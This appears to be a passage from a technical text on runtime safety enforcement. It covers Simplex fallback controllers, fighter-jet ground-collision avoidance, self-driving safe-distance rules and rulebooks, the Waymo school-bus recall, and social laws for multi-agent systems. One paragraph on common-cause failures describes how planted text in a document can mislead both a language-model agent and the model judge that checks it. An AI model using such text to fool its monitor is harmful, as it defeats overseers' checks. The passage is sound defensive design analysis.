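
Moving machines have the same problem. A warehouse robot heading for a wall keeps moving if the enforcement point only blocks its next command. Cutting the power might stop the robot, but a robot arm that loses power could drop its load, and an aircraft has to keep flying. These systems need a fallback, meaning an action or a simple controller that brings them to a safe state without the planner.

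### The Simplex architecture

Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* describes a general fallback design called the Simplex architecture. It combines a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified controller, and a rule for switching between them.

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, a 2008 position paper, illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow program, Bubble Sort, always sorts correctly. They also have a fast program that is too complicated to verify, and they run the two in separate virtual machines. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change, add or delete any, and then checks that the result is in order. If the order is wrong, or the fast program misses its deadline, Bubble Sort sorts the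 items instead.

The output is always correct, whatever the fast program does. Sha points out that this would hold even if a person did the sorting instead. The arrangement is worthwhile because checking the order of 1,000 items takes only 999 comparisons, while Bubble Sort may need 499,500 to sort them.

Steering commands are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a given command is correct. The Simplex architecture instead checks the state that the command could lead to. It rejects a command that might put the machine in a state from which the simple controller could not recover, and accepts every other command without confirming that it is correct.

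Let S be the set of safe states. The recoverable region R contains the states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe:

R = {x ∈ S : starting from x, the simple controller keeps the system in S}

Suppose the switching rule runs every Δ seconds. Let Reach(x, Δ) be all the states that the system could pass through before the next check, or be in at that check, whatever the complex controller commands. The complex controller keeps control as long as

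Reach(x, Δ) ⊆ R

Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. If the system starts in R and the condition holds, it will still be in R at the next check. So when the condition first fails, the system is in R, and the simple controller can keep it safe from there. This holds for any complex controller, including a neural network, a language model or a human operator.

Suppose a robot is x metres from a wall, so the safe states are those with x ≥ 0. Its top speed is 2 metres per second, and the simple controller brakes, which slows it by 2 metres per second every second. The robot needs at most 2² / (2 × 2) = 1 metre to stop, so the recoverable region is x ≥ 1. If the rule runs every half-second, the robot can travel up to 1 metre between checks, so the complex controller keeps control only while x − 1 ≥ 1, or x ≥ 2.

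| Distance at the check | Shortest possible distance at the next check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4 m | 2.4 m | Complex controller keeps control |
| 2.4 m | 1.4 m | Complex controller keeps control |
| 1.4 m | 0.4 m | Simple controller brakes, and the robot stops at least 0.4 m from the wall |

A rule that switched controllers only after the robot left the recoverable region would fail here. At 1.4 metres the robot is still inside the region, so the complex controller would keep running. Half a second later the robot could be 0.4 metres from the wall with a stopping distance of 1 metre.

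The safety margin prevents the complex controller from working within 2 metres of a wall. Running the rule every tenth of a second would reduce that limit to 1.2 metres. The designer also has to decide when the complex controller may take over again. In this example, the simple controller could back the robot away until x is comfortably above 2.

The guarantee also depends on an accurate physical model. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the stopping distance doubles to 2 metres, and a robot that starts braking at 1.4 metres hits the wall. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change how a system behaves, so that the original Simplex design no longer works. They propose a version for software and physical failures that happen together.

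Sha lists three properties of a fallback that engineers must verify. Faults in the complex part must not be able to corrupt the simple controller or the switching software. The simple controller must run on time. It must also work correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed could happen. One suggestion is to put the simple controller on a separate programmable chip, where operating-system faults cannot affect it.

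If both controllers run on one computer, a crash may stop them together. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) designed a base controller that lets the whole computer restart while the machine is operating. It keeps the machine within a safe region as long as it updates the motors or other actuators at least once after every restart. The region has to allow for the restart time. The robot in the example could travel 6 metres during a three-second restart, so it would have to begin at least 7 metres from the wall, or have brakes that engage automatically if it loses the signal.

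The Boeing 777's flight controls use the same principle. The normal controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747, which airlines had flown for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

During a flight change, a customer's booking is recoverable if a small fallback program can still finish the change or restore the old seat. If the airline's booking system holds the old seat for 24 hours after a cancellation, the fallback has to act within that time. The fallback needs its own credentials and a record of which steps have finished. Without that record, it might book a second seat for a customer whose new booking went through just before the crash.

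### Collision avoidance in fighter aircraft

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, does something similar for human pilots, who can lose consciousness or misjudge which way is up. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, from the Federal Aviation Administration's VAIL Project, describes a monitor that predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with stored ground elevations, and an avoidance controller that takes over if a collision is imminent. *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, describes the manoeuvre as a roll to wings-level followed by a pull of five times the force of gravity. The pilot can override it.

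Tests of the automatic ground collision avoidance system that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, according to the U.S. Air Force's Air Combat Command. The system entered service on F-16s in 2014. The latest dated count of aircraft saved is 12 F-16s and three F-22s, from The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022). The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) described continuing expansion and upgrades but gave no new total.

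In the clearest F-22 case, from June 2020, a disoriented pilot in Alaska rolled the aircraft almost upside down and began to dive. The system took over at 13,520 feet above sea level, when the aircraft was flying at about 600 miles per hour. By the end of the recovery, it was about 2,600 feet above the ground.

Counting saves requires judging what would have happened without the system, and experts disagree. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts all three F-22 events, while Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska. In the 2016 event, the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without an automatic manoeuvre, so the case is evidence for giving warnings but not for taking control. Instead of following the terrain, the F-22 version relies on a minimum altitude that the pilot sets, and Lockheed Martin said it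 had too little data from this version to do its usual analysis. The Safety Center said it had reviewed all three events thoroughly.

The crash record is stronger evidence than any single save. Lockheed Martin reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The FAA VAIL Project reports no such accident in more than eight years among F-16s with the system. The comparison has no control group, so changes in training or missions may explain some of the improvement.

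The design rules for Auto GCAS rank doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. If the system cannot verify its reading of the aircraft's orientation, it switches itself off, because a "recovery" based on a false reading could fly the aircraft into the ground. In effect, it fails open. That is reasonable when a trained pilot is flying, since the pilot is usually right and a wrong intervention can kill. KAoS refuses when a fact is missing, which suits a refund better because the customer can wait.

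The rule against interference exists because pilots switch off systems that keep interrupting them. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an FAA-sponsored study of how to certify the technology for small aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) observe that operators often ignore or disable warning systems that produce many nuisance alerts. They define a nuisance alert as an inappropriate or unnecessary alert from a system that is working correctly.

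The system waits as long as it safely can to avoid nuisance activations. A fighter can pull up sharply, so its system can wait until the ground is very close. A small aircraft climbs poorly and would have to start its recovery earlier, which risks more false alarms. Its controller therefore chooses between a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn, since a turn may avoid a hill that the aircraft could not climb over. LeClair and colleagues report few nuisance activations in a test of 53 flights, but they also found critical deficiencies in the experimental software.

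Designers of agent checkers face the same trade-off, but an agent cannot switch off a properly separated checker. The airline's managers can, and Mondl and colleagues expect developers to switch a checker off if it obstructs too much work. An airline that copies the Auto GCAS rules would intervene only when confident that an action is forbidden. That makes sense only if its agent is usually right and the airline can reverse most mistakes.

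### Failures with a common cause

A fallback or a checker helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the part it protects. Suppose a planner proposes a forbidden action in 1% of cases and the checker misses 1% of those. If the failures are independent, one forbidden action gets through in every 10,000 cases. Now suppose that a tenth of the planner's mistakes have a cause that also defeats the checker, such as a false entry in a database that both use. The rate becomes

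0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 in 10,000. Making the checker ten times more accurate on the other mistakes would reduce this only to about 10 in 10,000. Removing the shared cause would help far more.

If the same language model plans the actions and judges them, it may misread an ambiguous rule the same way both times. Planted text can also affect both steps. Google's model judge receives the chat history, so a document that misled the agent may reach the judge too. Using a different model for the judge should reduce these shared mistakes, though models trained on similar text may still make similar ones. Planted text cannot change the result of a rule that compares two card numbers, because the rule does not interpret the document.

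**A shared sensor** can defeat a physical fallback. If the warehouse robot's distance sensor reads 3 metres when the wall is 1 metre away, the complex controller will keep driving, and the switching rule won't hand control to the simple controller, which would brake. A second sensor of a different kind would help, and the rule could use whichever reading is shorter. But a sensor that wrongly reads "too close" would then stop the robot unnecessarily, a nuisance activation.

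Automation can also hide a bad reading from the person who is supposed to catch it. AVweb's *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* reports on a November 2026 safety briefing warning private pilots that faulty sensor inputs can go unnoticed while an autopilot holds the aircraft's heading or altitude.

**Shared records** cause the same trouble in software. If the booking database wrongly lists a flown flight as unused, the agent will plan the cancellation and the checker will approve it. A checker can detect a missing fact, but it can't tell a false fact from a true one using the same record. The airline can compare the booking with a separate source, such as boarding records, before it allows an expensive action. At PocketOS, the live data and the backups depended on the same storage volume, so one deletion removed both.

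Engineers often try to avoid common failures by building several different versions of a program. In the 2001 paper, Sha questions whether this kind of diversity really makes software more robust, given limited resources for development. A calculation with invented figures shows the difficulty. It uses the standard reliability function in University of Illinois' *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides based on Sha's:

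R(t) = e^(−λt)

R(t) is the probability that a program runs for time t without failing, and λ is its failure rate, assumed to equal the program's complexity divided by the effort spent building and testing it. The budget is 10 units of effort, the complex program has complexity 1, a simple one has complexity 0.1, and t = 1.

| How the team spends the budget | Probability of keeping the critical function |
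|---|---|
| One complex program | 90.5% |
| Three complex versions that vote, with the budget split equally | 83.3% |
| One complex program and one simple fallback, with the budget split equally | At least 98.0% |

Voting among three versions does worse than a single program, even though the calculation assumes the three fail independently, because each version gets only a third of the effort. The simple fallback reaches 98.0% by itself. That figure assumes the switching rule always works and the fallback receives correct facts, so a broken distance sensor would make the fallback fail too.

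## Safe-distance rules and route planning in self-driving cars

A self-driving car has the same problem as the warehouse robot heading for a wall, except that the obstacle is often another vehicle and someone else decides when it brakes. Rules for cars therefore depend on assumptions about what other people will do. Engineers have derived some of these rules mathematically, and US regulators have documented what happened when a rule about school buses failed on public roads.

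### Routes, manoeuvres and pedals

A car's software makes decisions at three levels.

| Level | Typical decision | Rules that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Route choice | Which streets to take to the airport | Road closures, banned turns |
| Manoeuvre choice | Whether to overtake a van or wait behind it | Right of way, lane markings, stopping for school buses |
| Motion control | How hard to brake and steer | Safe distance, speed limit |

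An independent rule layer usually checks either the car's planned path for the next few seconds or the commands going to the brakes and steering.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye argued in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) for explicit safety rules because testing alone cannot establish that a planner is safe. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once per million hours, and the researchers thought society would expect machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating that by driving would take about 30 billion miles, and any change to the planning software would require driving them again. A rule that limits every planner in the same way doesn't have to be proved again when the planner changes.

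### Deriving the safe distance

Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. It does not promise that a car will never be in an accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't stop its neighbours from swerving into it. The aim is that the car never causes one. The model has five rules:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
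3. Don't insist on the right of way if another driver fails to give it.
4. Take care where the view is limited.
5. Avoid any accident that you can avoid without causing another.

The first rule requires a distance long enough to avoid a collision in the worst reasonable case. In that case, the front car, travelling at speed v_f, brakes at a_max,brake, the maximum rate assumed in the model. The rear car, travelling at speed v_r, takes time ρ to react and may accelerate at up to a_max,accel until then. It then brakes at a rate of at least a_min,brake until it stops.

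During the response time the rear car travels v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + ρ a_max,accel. A car braking steadily from speed v at rate a needs v²/2a to stop. The gap has to cover everything the rear car travels, less what the front car travels before it stops:

d_min = [ v_r ρ + ½ a_max,accel ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_max,accel)² / (2 a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2 a_max,brake) ]₊

The subscript plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

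Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s² or more, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most.

| Stage | Rear car travels | Front car travels |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car reacts, reaching 21.5 m/s | 10.4 m | Included below |
| Each car brakes to a stop | 57.8 m | 25.0 m |
| Total | 68.2 m | 25.0 m |

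The difference is 43.2 metres, a little more than the 40 metres that a two-second rule would give at this speed. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 23.9 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to react | 62.6 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 48.2 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 68.2 m |

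A planner would have to keep almost twice the distance on the same road if its designers assumed the car would brake at 4 m/s² instead of 6 m/s².

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalises RSS for cars following one another and proves, in the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars obeying it do not collide. The proof also covers the code generated from the model, but only for cars that move as the model describes.

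### When the gap is too short

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap falls below the safe distance, even if nobody is braking. During the response time, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a_max,accel. After that, it must brake at a_min,brake or harder until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe.

Suppose another car pulls in 30 metres ahead, also at 20 m/s. The planner may choose to hold speed to reach an exit, but the rule requires braking. At about 17.6 m/s, 30 metres becomes a safe distance, so after reacting, the car has to brake at 4 m/s² for only about 0.6 seconds. The planner is then free again. This resembles the Simplex architecture's switching rule, with firm braking as the simple controller.

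Two cars collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so the model requires a response only when both distances are unsafe. A car that has been following another must brake, while a car that has been driving beside another must stop drifting towards it. If the other driver doesn't respond properly, the fifth rule requires an evasive manoeuvre unless it would endanger anyone else.

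The software calculates a separate acceleration limit for each nearby car and obeys the strictest. This works because the limits never contradict each other on lanes that run the same way. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered also requiring a car to speed up when another approaches fast from behind, but left this out because a car between two others might then have to brake and accelerate at the same time. Where roads cross, the limits can still conflict, and the model needs right-of-way rules to determine who yields.

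### What IEEE 2846 standardises

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to set the parameters, because those values determine what each driver may assume about the others. The industry has since agreed on a common list of assumptions, published as IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022). For a set of traffic scenarios, the standard defines the minimum assumptions about other road users' foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models, such as how hard the car in front might brake.

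A 2025 amendment adds lane changes and more types of road user. A companion guide, IEEE 3321-2024, describes ways to find suitable values, so two manufacturers can follow the standard and still keep different distances. According to *WG*, the page of the IEEE working group that wrote the standard, it does not cover errors in perception and prediction or guarantee that the whole system is safe.

### Rulebooks

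Safe-distance rules address collisions, but traffic law also covers lane markings, speed and many other matters. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes how researchers have translated German highway rules into temporal logic, a notation for statements about time and order. Precisely worded rules can still conflict, as when a driver has to cross a line to avoid an obstacle.

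*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes the method that the self-driving car company nuTonomy used for such conflicts. Each rule is a function that gives every possible trajectory a score of zero or more for how badly it breaks the rule. A speed-limit rule might return the time spent above 45 km/h, so that a car that has to speed does so as briefly as possible. A rulebook is a set of these rules ranked by priority, though it may leave some pairs unranked.

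Trajectory x is at least as good as trajectory y if, whenever x breaks a rule more than y does, x also breaks some more important rule less. In symbols:

for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

In one of their examples, a stopped vehicle blocks the car's lane, and there are four ways to respond.

| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane line | Too close to the vehicle | Length |
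|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: stop behind it | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b: squeeze past inside the lane | No | No | Yes | Second |
| c: cross the line | No | Yes | No | Third |
| d: cross the line on a longer path | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Suppose getting past the blockage ranks highest, a short path ranks lowest, and lane keeping and clearance rank in the middle, with neither above the other. Stopping is then the worst choice, and c beats d because it is shorter. The rulebook does not rank b against c, since b breaks the clearance rule and c breaks the lane rule. The car crosses the line if the developers rank clearance above lane keeping, and squeezes past if they choose the opposite order. Censi and colleagues obtained both behaviours from their test car's planner by swapping the order of the two rules.

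Nothing in a rulebook is strictly forbidden, so the car always has a least bad option. This makes a rulebook hard to enforce from outside the planner. Crossing a lane line, for example, is acceptable only if no available trajectory is better, which cannot be checked from a single trajectory. At nuTonomy, the planner itself searched for the best trajectory under the rulebook. A separate layer could still enforce the few highest-priority rules, such as avoiding collisions, and leave the rest to the planner.

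A planner can also fail to find the trajectory that best satisfies its rules. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compares a new planning method with an existing one under the same five fully ranked rules. The two tied in 117 of 150 ordinary driving scenarios. The new method found the better trajectory in 13 of 15 variants of a scenario in which another vehicle cut in front of the car and braked for a traffic jam. Since the rules were the same, the difference came from the planning.

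Another of nuTonomy's experiments shows how much the ranking matters. The planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was travelling at 9.5 m/s. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², a collision was unavoidable. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way, although the impact was faster.

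Censi and colleagues wanted national or global regulation to set the priorities that concern safety and liability after a public debate, rather than leaving such choices to engineers. Manufacturers could then add lower-ranked rules without reversing any preference already fixed. NuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

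### Objections to fixed rules

People choose the parameters in a safe-distance formula, and no single choice suits every road. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) reports on a joint project with Intel that examined RSS, which Intel was using in its Mobileye test cars. Ice, slopes, curves, worn tyres and hot brakes all reduce braking, and the car in front may have better brakes than assumed. If a wet road halved both cars' braking in the example above, the safe distance would rise from 43 to 76 metres. A car that always kept the distance needed on an icy hill would be safe, but few people would want to ride in it.

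Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can give too short a distance, because it compares only where the two cars come to rest. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4, with the other figures unchanged. The formula gives a safe distance of zero, because the rear car needs less distance to stop. But while the rear car is reacting and then slowing to the front car's speed, it closes in by 2.4 metres, so a smaller gap would end in a crash. The original proof assumed that the front car had the stronger brakes. Koopman and colleagues supplied a corrected formula for when the rear car does.

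To handle changing conditions, they divide driving into many narrow sets of conditions, such as dry and level or wet and downhill, and prove the rule safe within each. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the conditions correctly. *VLM-CASE* (2026) extends this idea by using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to adapt the safety margins to the surroundings. This avoids some unnecessarily large margins, but it also puts a learned model back inside the safety check. If the model mistakes ice for wet tarmac, the margin will be too short.

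Even a correct safe-distance formula does not protect a car that measures the gap wrongly or misses the other vehicle. To address this, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose detecting every object in at least two independent ways, but heavy rain can affect cameras and laser sensors at the same time.

Cautious rules can also hold up traffic. At 20 m/s, a lane carries about 1,500 five-metre cars an hour with 43-metre gaps, and about 2,500 with the 24-metre gaps that stronger braking allows. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) reports that about 8% of the time, drivers in German traffic recordings were closer than a similar safe-distance rule allows, and that roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the car behind.

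A car that waited for the full gap at every lane change could wait a long time in dense traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this and rejected any interpretation of "careful" that allows a lane change only if nobody else has to adjust. They also note that a robotic car can react faster and brake harder than a typical driver, which justifies shorter gaps. That holds for the car's own reactions, but the car still has to estimate how hard the vehicle in front can brake.

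Some rules need judgement about which matters most in a given situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may drive against traffic because making progress outranks keeping to the correct side. Developers can write a separate ranking for each kind of situation, but they must anticipate each one, and the car must recognise it.

### Rule layers around learned planners

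Many recent driving systems use a neural network, trained on examples of driving, to turn sensor readings into a path or directly into commands. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that developers do not normally include traffic law in the networks' training objective. The networks comply with the law because the drivers they imitate usually did, or because a filter afterwards removes trajectories that break the rules. Either method can fail in unfamiliar conditions.

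Rule-based components remain common in research systems. According to *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026), the strongest recent planners on nuPlan, a driving benchmark, combine learning with rules that select or refine the trajectory. Those planners receive perfect information about their surroundings, which real cars lack. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) distinguishes rules inside the driving model from rules in an external safety system. Its example of an external system, SafetyNet, changes a network's planned path if the car could not physically follow it, or if the path would break a traffic rule or probably end in a collision.

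Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, built a layer that checks the final commands of an already trained network. It has five rules, covering obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering too sharply at speed. The obstacle rule uses a safe distance of the RSS type. For a red light at distance d, the guard computes the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

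v_stop = √(2 × a_brake × d)

A car braking at 4 m/s² can stop within 20 metres only from 12.6 m/s or less, so a car doing 15 m/s must slow down if it has to stop at a light 20 metres away. Each rule limits the pedals or the steering, and the guard replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. For example, if the network outputs 60% throttle with slight left steering, but an obstacle requires at least 30% braking, the guard sends 30% braking and keeps the steering.

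In simulated tests on rare and difficult situations, the guard raised the network's success rate by 15% and cut safety-critical collisions by up to 53%. The overall driving score stayed the same. The researchers tested it with one network, which they did not retrain.

Their guard is a separate module, but it takes most of its facts from the network's outputs, so if the network misreads a red light, the guard will probably misread it too. Radar provides some protection, because it lets the guard brake for a solid object that the network has not recognised. The obstacle rule also uses the network's planned path. If that path swerves round an obstacle, the guard checks a narrower area, since it would otherwise block every attempt to get past. This means a bad swerve can loosen the rule that should prevent it.

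### Robotaxis and school buses

In many US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's self-driving taxis sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened an investigation by NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, describes a case in Atlanta. The car came out of a side street, stopped, and then drove around the front of the bus and along its left side, passing near children who were getting off.

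NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. Waymo's software had a feature to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. While waiting for a bus, the software sometimes concluded that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved off to clear the road. The feature already existed, but the problem began with an August 2025 software release that changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. That change could alter the combined effect of the rules for waiting and clearing the road without anyone editing either rule.

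The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. By 17 November 2025 it had installed software that no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a bus. In a rulebook, this fix would be a single change of priority.

A separate rule that held the car still while its cameras detected an extended stop arm would have blocked these departures, regardless of the prediction software's output. A safe-distance rule would not have helped, because a car can pass a bus while keeping a safe distance from every other vehicle.

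The violations continued after the update. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Austin school district had documented 23 by late January. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

One of the later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

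A rule layer that relied on the assistant's answer would also have let the car go. The layer could instead keep the car stopped whenever the cameras detected active signals or the assistant reported them. A mistaken camera reading would then sometimes make the car block a street. This is a smaller harm than driving past children who are crossing, unless the car is blocking an ambulance.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March 2026. Citations are an incomplete count of violations, because in Austin they depended on bus-mounted cameras and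 on the district reporting the recordings to the police.

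## Rules for groups of agents

Groups of agents need many rules that work only if other agents follow them too. Driving on the right is this kind of rule, since it protects a driver only if oncoming drivers also do it. Stopping for a school bus is different because it protects the children on the road whatever other drivers do.

### Why good planners still need shared rules

Suppose two warehouse robots face each other in a narrow aisle, and each plans to drive straight to its shelf. Either plan would work alone, but together they cause a collision. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes two extreme remedies. The first is for one programmer to write the behaviour of every robot. That programmer would have to rework the whole system whenever somebody added a robot, and in a Stanford project of the time, members of a department were to program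 100 or so robots individually. The second is for the robots to settle each conflict as it arises, by negotiating or asking a supervisor. Without rules agreed in advance, the robots might have to negotiate at every step, or the supervisor might receive more requests than it could handle.

Shoham and Tennenholtz propose social laws, which are restrictions that every programmer accepts and can assume the others have accepted. If all robots keep to the right of the path, they avoid meeting head-on without having to negotiate. Each planner can't use routes on the left, but it can predict where the other robots will drive.

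Predictability is similarly useful to animals, according to *Social Order and Adaptability in Animal and Human Cultures* by Feltovich, Bradshaw and colleagues. Some male birds remember their neighbours' songs and territories, which makes it much easier to re-establish a boundary with a familiar neighbour than to settle one with a stranger.

### Traffic laws for robots on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz worked out traffic laws for m robots on an n-by-n grid to show what a social law can guarantee. At each step, a robot stays put or moves to a neighbouring square, and two robots collide if they are on the same square. Each robot receives target squares from time to time and plans its own route to them.

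The simplest law suits robots that cannot sense each other. Every robot must move one square per step along the same fixed circuit, which covers the whole grid. The gaps between robots never change, so they cannot collide. But the law leaves the planner nothing to decide, and trips can be long. On a 100 by 100 grid, the circuit has 10,000 squares, so a robot needs 9,999 moves to reach the square just behind it.

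A more flexible law assumes that robots can detect others on adjacent squares and that there are few of them, roughly √n at most, or 10 on this grid. In simplified form:

1. Main roads divide the grid into blocks of 2m by 2m squares.
2. Main roads are one-way, and the direction alternates from each row or column to the next.
3. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first.
4. A robot may turn only a small, fixed number of times before it leaves the main roads.
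5. Inside a block, robots enter at the same point, wait for a set time, and then cross to a common exit point in a fixed number of moves, by a route of their choice.

Because every crossing takes the same number of moves, the robot that started earlier is always nearer the exit point, and two crossing robots never share a square. Shoham and Tennenholtz state that the law prevents all collisions. They also show that if a robot alone on the grid would need t steps to reach its goal, it has a plan under the law that takes at most

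t + 2n + o(n)

steps, where o(n) stands for terms that grow more slowly than n. A trip of 100 steps on the 100-by-100 grid would therefore take about 300, plus the smaller terms, which may matter on a grid of that size. Most of the delay is the wait inside the block. A robot can switch off its engine while it waits, so long trips use almost no extra energy.

### What makes a law useful

A law that forbade all movement would also prevent collisions. To exclude such laws, Shoham and Tennenholtz define a useful law. They choose a set F of focal states, which are the situations that agents may need to get to or start from. A legal plan picks a permitted action in every state. A law is useful if

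for all s₁, s₂ in F, some legal plan reaches s₂ in every execution that starts from s₁

The plan has to succeed whatever the other agents do, as long as they obey the law. Without a law, another robot could block or hit the planner's robot, so no plan would be certain to succeed. But if the law were too strict, no permitted plan would reach the goal.

Finding a useful law is an NP-complete problem, so no program can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a set of agents. The puzzle is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause in a list. An agent has to pass through one state per clause, and the action that stands for "x is true" moves it forward only if the law forbids the action that stands for "x is false". Any law that lets the agent reach the end gives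 a solution to the puzzle.

The difficulty of finding a law matters less than it would for planning, because designers need to find a law only once, before the agents start. The search becomes tractable when an agent's state splits into separate parts, such as a robot's location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part. People can also think of good laws without a search, as they did with driving on the right.

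Several useful laws may exist for the same agents. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, prefer one that imposes as few constraints as possible while still letting agents reach their goals. This gives agents the most freedom to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage a rogue agent could do. Tennenholtz (1998) pointed out that when different designers build the agents, obeying some laws may be irrational. For example, a robot that drives the wrong way down a main road might arrive sooner, while the other robots share the risk of a crash.

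### Norms and policies

Researchers have taken two main approaches to compliance, one based on norms and the other on policies. Bradshaw and colleagues contrast them in three respects:

| | Norms | Policies |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Designers fix them in advance, or agents learn and refine them | Administrators can change them while agents are running |
| Consent | Agents decide whether to adopt them | They bind agents that have not agreed to them or do not know about them |
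| Enforcement | Incentives and sanctions, after the act | Prevention wherever possible, before the act |

Prevention is better when the harm is irreversible or the agent is faulty, since incentives don't correct bugs. But sanctions can deal with some misconduct that prevention cannot. Suppose the airline buys spare parts through a supplier's agent, which promises delivery by Friday. If the parts don't arrive, the airline has no action to block, but it can stop ordering from that supplier. The same applies if the agent describes a used part as new, because the airline can't tell that the description is false until somebody inspects the part. Sanctions can also support vague standards, such as fair dealing, that nobody can turn into a precise rule.

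Whether a sanction deters depends on the chance of detection. If a dishonest act gains g, the buyer discovers it with probability p, and the penalty is S, the act stops paying when

p × S > g

If the supplier gains 200 euros from each mislabelled part and the airline discovers one in four, the penalty has to exceed 800 euros to deter mislabelling. This works only if someone at the supplier responds to costs and the offender cannot escape the penalty by registering a new agent under another name. Sanctions therefore work better against an agent's owner than against the agent.

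The two approaches also work together, as in KAoS, which blocks forbidden actions but relies mainly on monitoring and sanctions for duties.

### Enforcing rules on messages

When agents belong to different organisations, no single administrator may control all their computers. *Law-Governed Interaction*, by Minsky and Ungureanu, therefore places enforcement on the messages that agents exchange. Each agent has a controller, a trusted program that handles its messages. All the controllers apply the same law, and each keeps a record that its agent cannot edit, containing information such as the agent's role or remaining budget.

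1. An agent gives its controller a message for another agent.
2. The controller looks up what the law requires, given the message and the sender's record.
3. It forwards, changes or drops the message, and updates the record.
4. The recipient's controller applies the law again before it delivers the message.

Each ruling depends only on the event and the local record, so the controllers do not need a central coordinator, which could become a bottleneck and would stop the whole group if it failed. Each forwarded message carries a hash, a short code computed from the text of the law, and the recipient's controller rejects the message if the hash does not match that of its own law.

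Minsky and Ungureanu use the example of a database that many clients share. To prevent overload, a regulator hands out query budgets:

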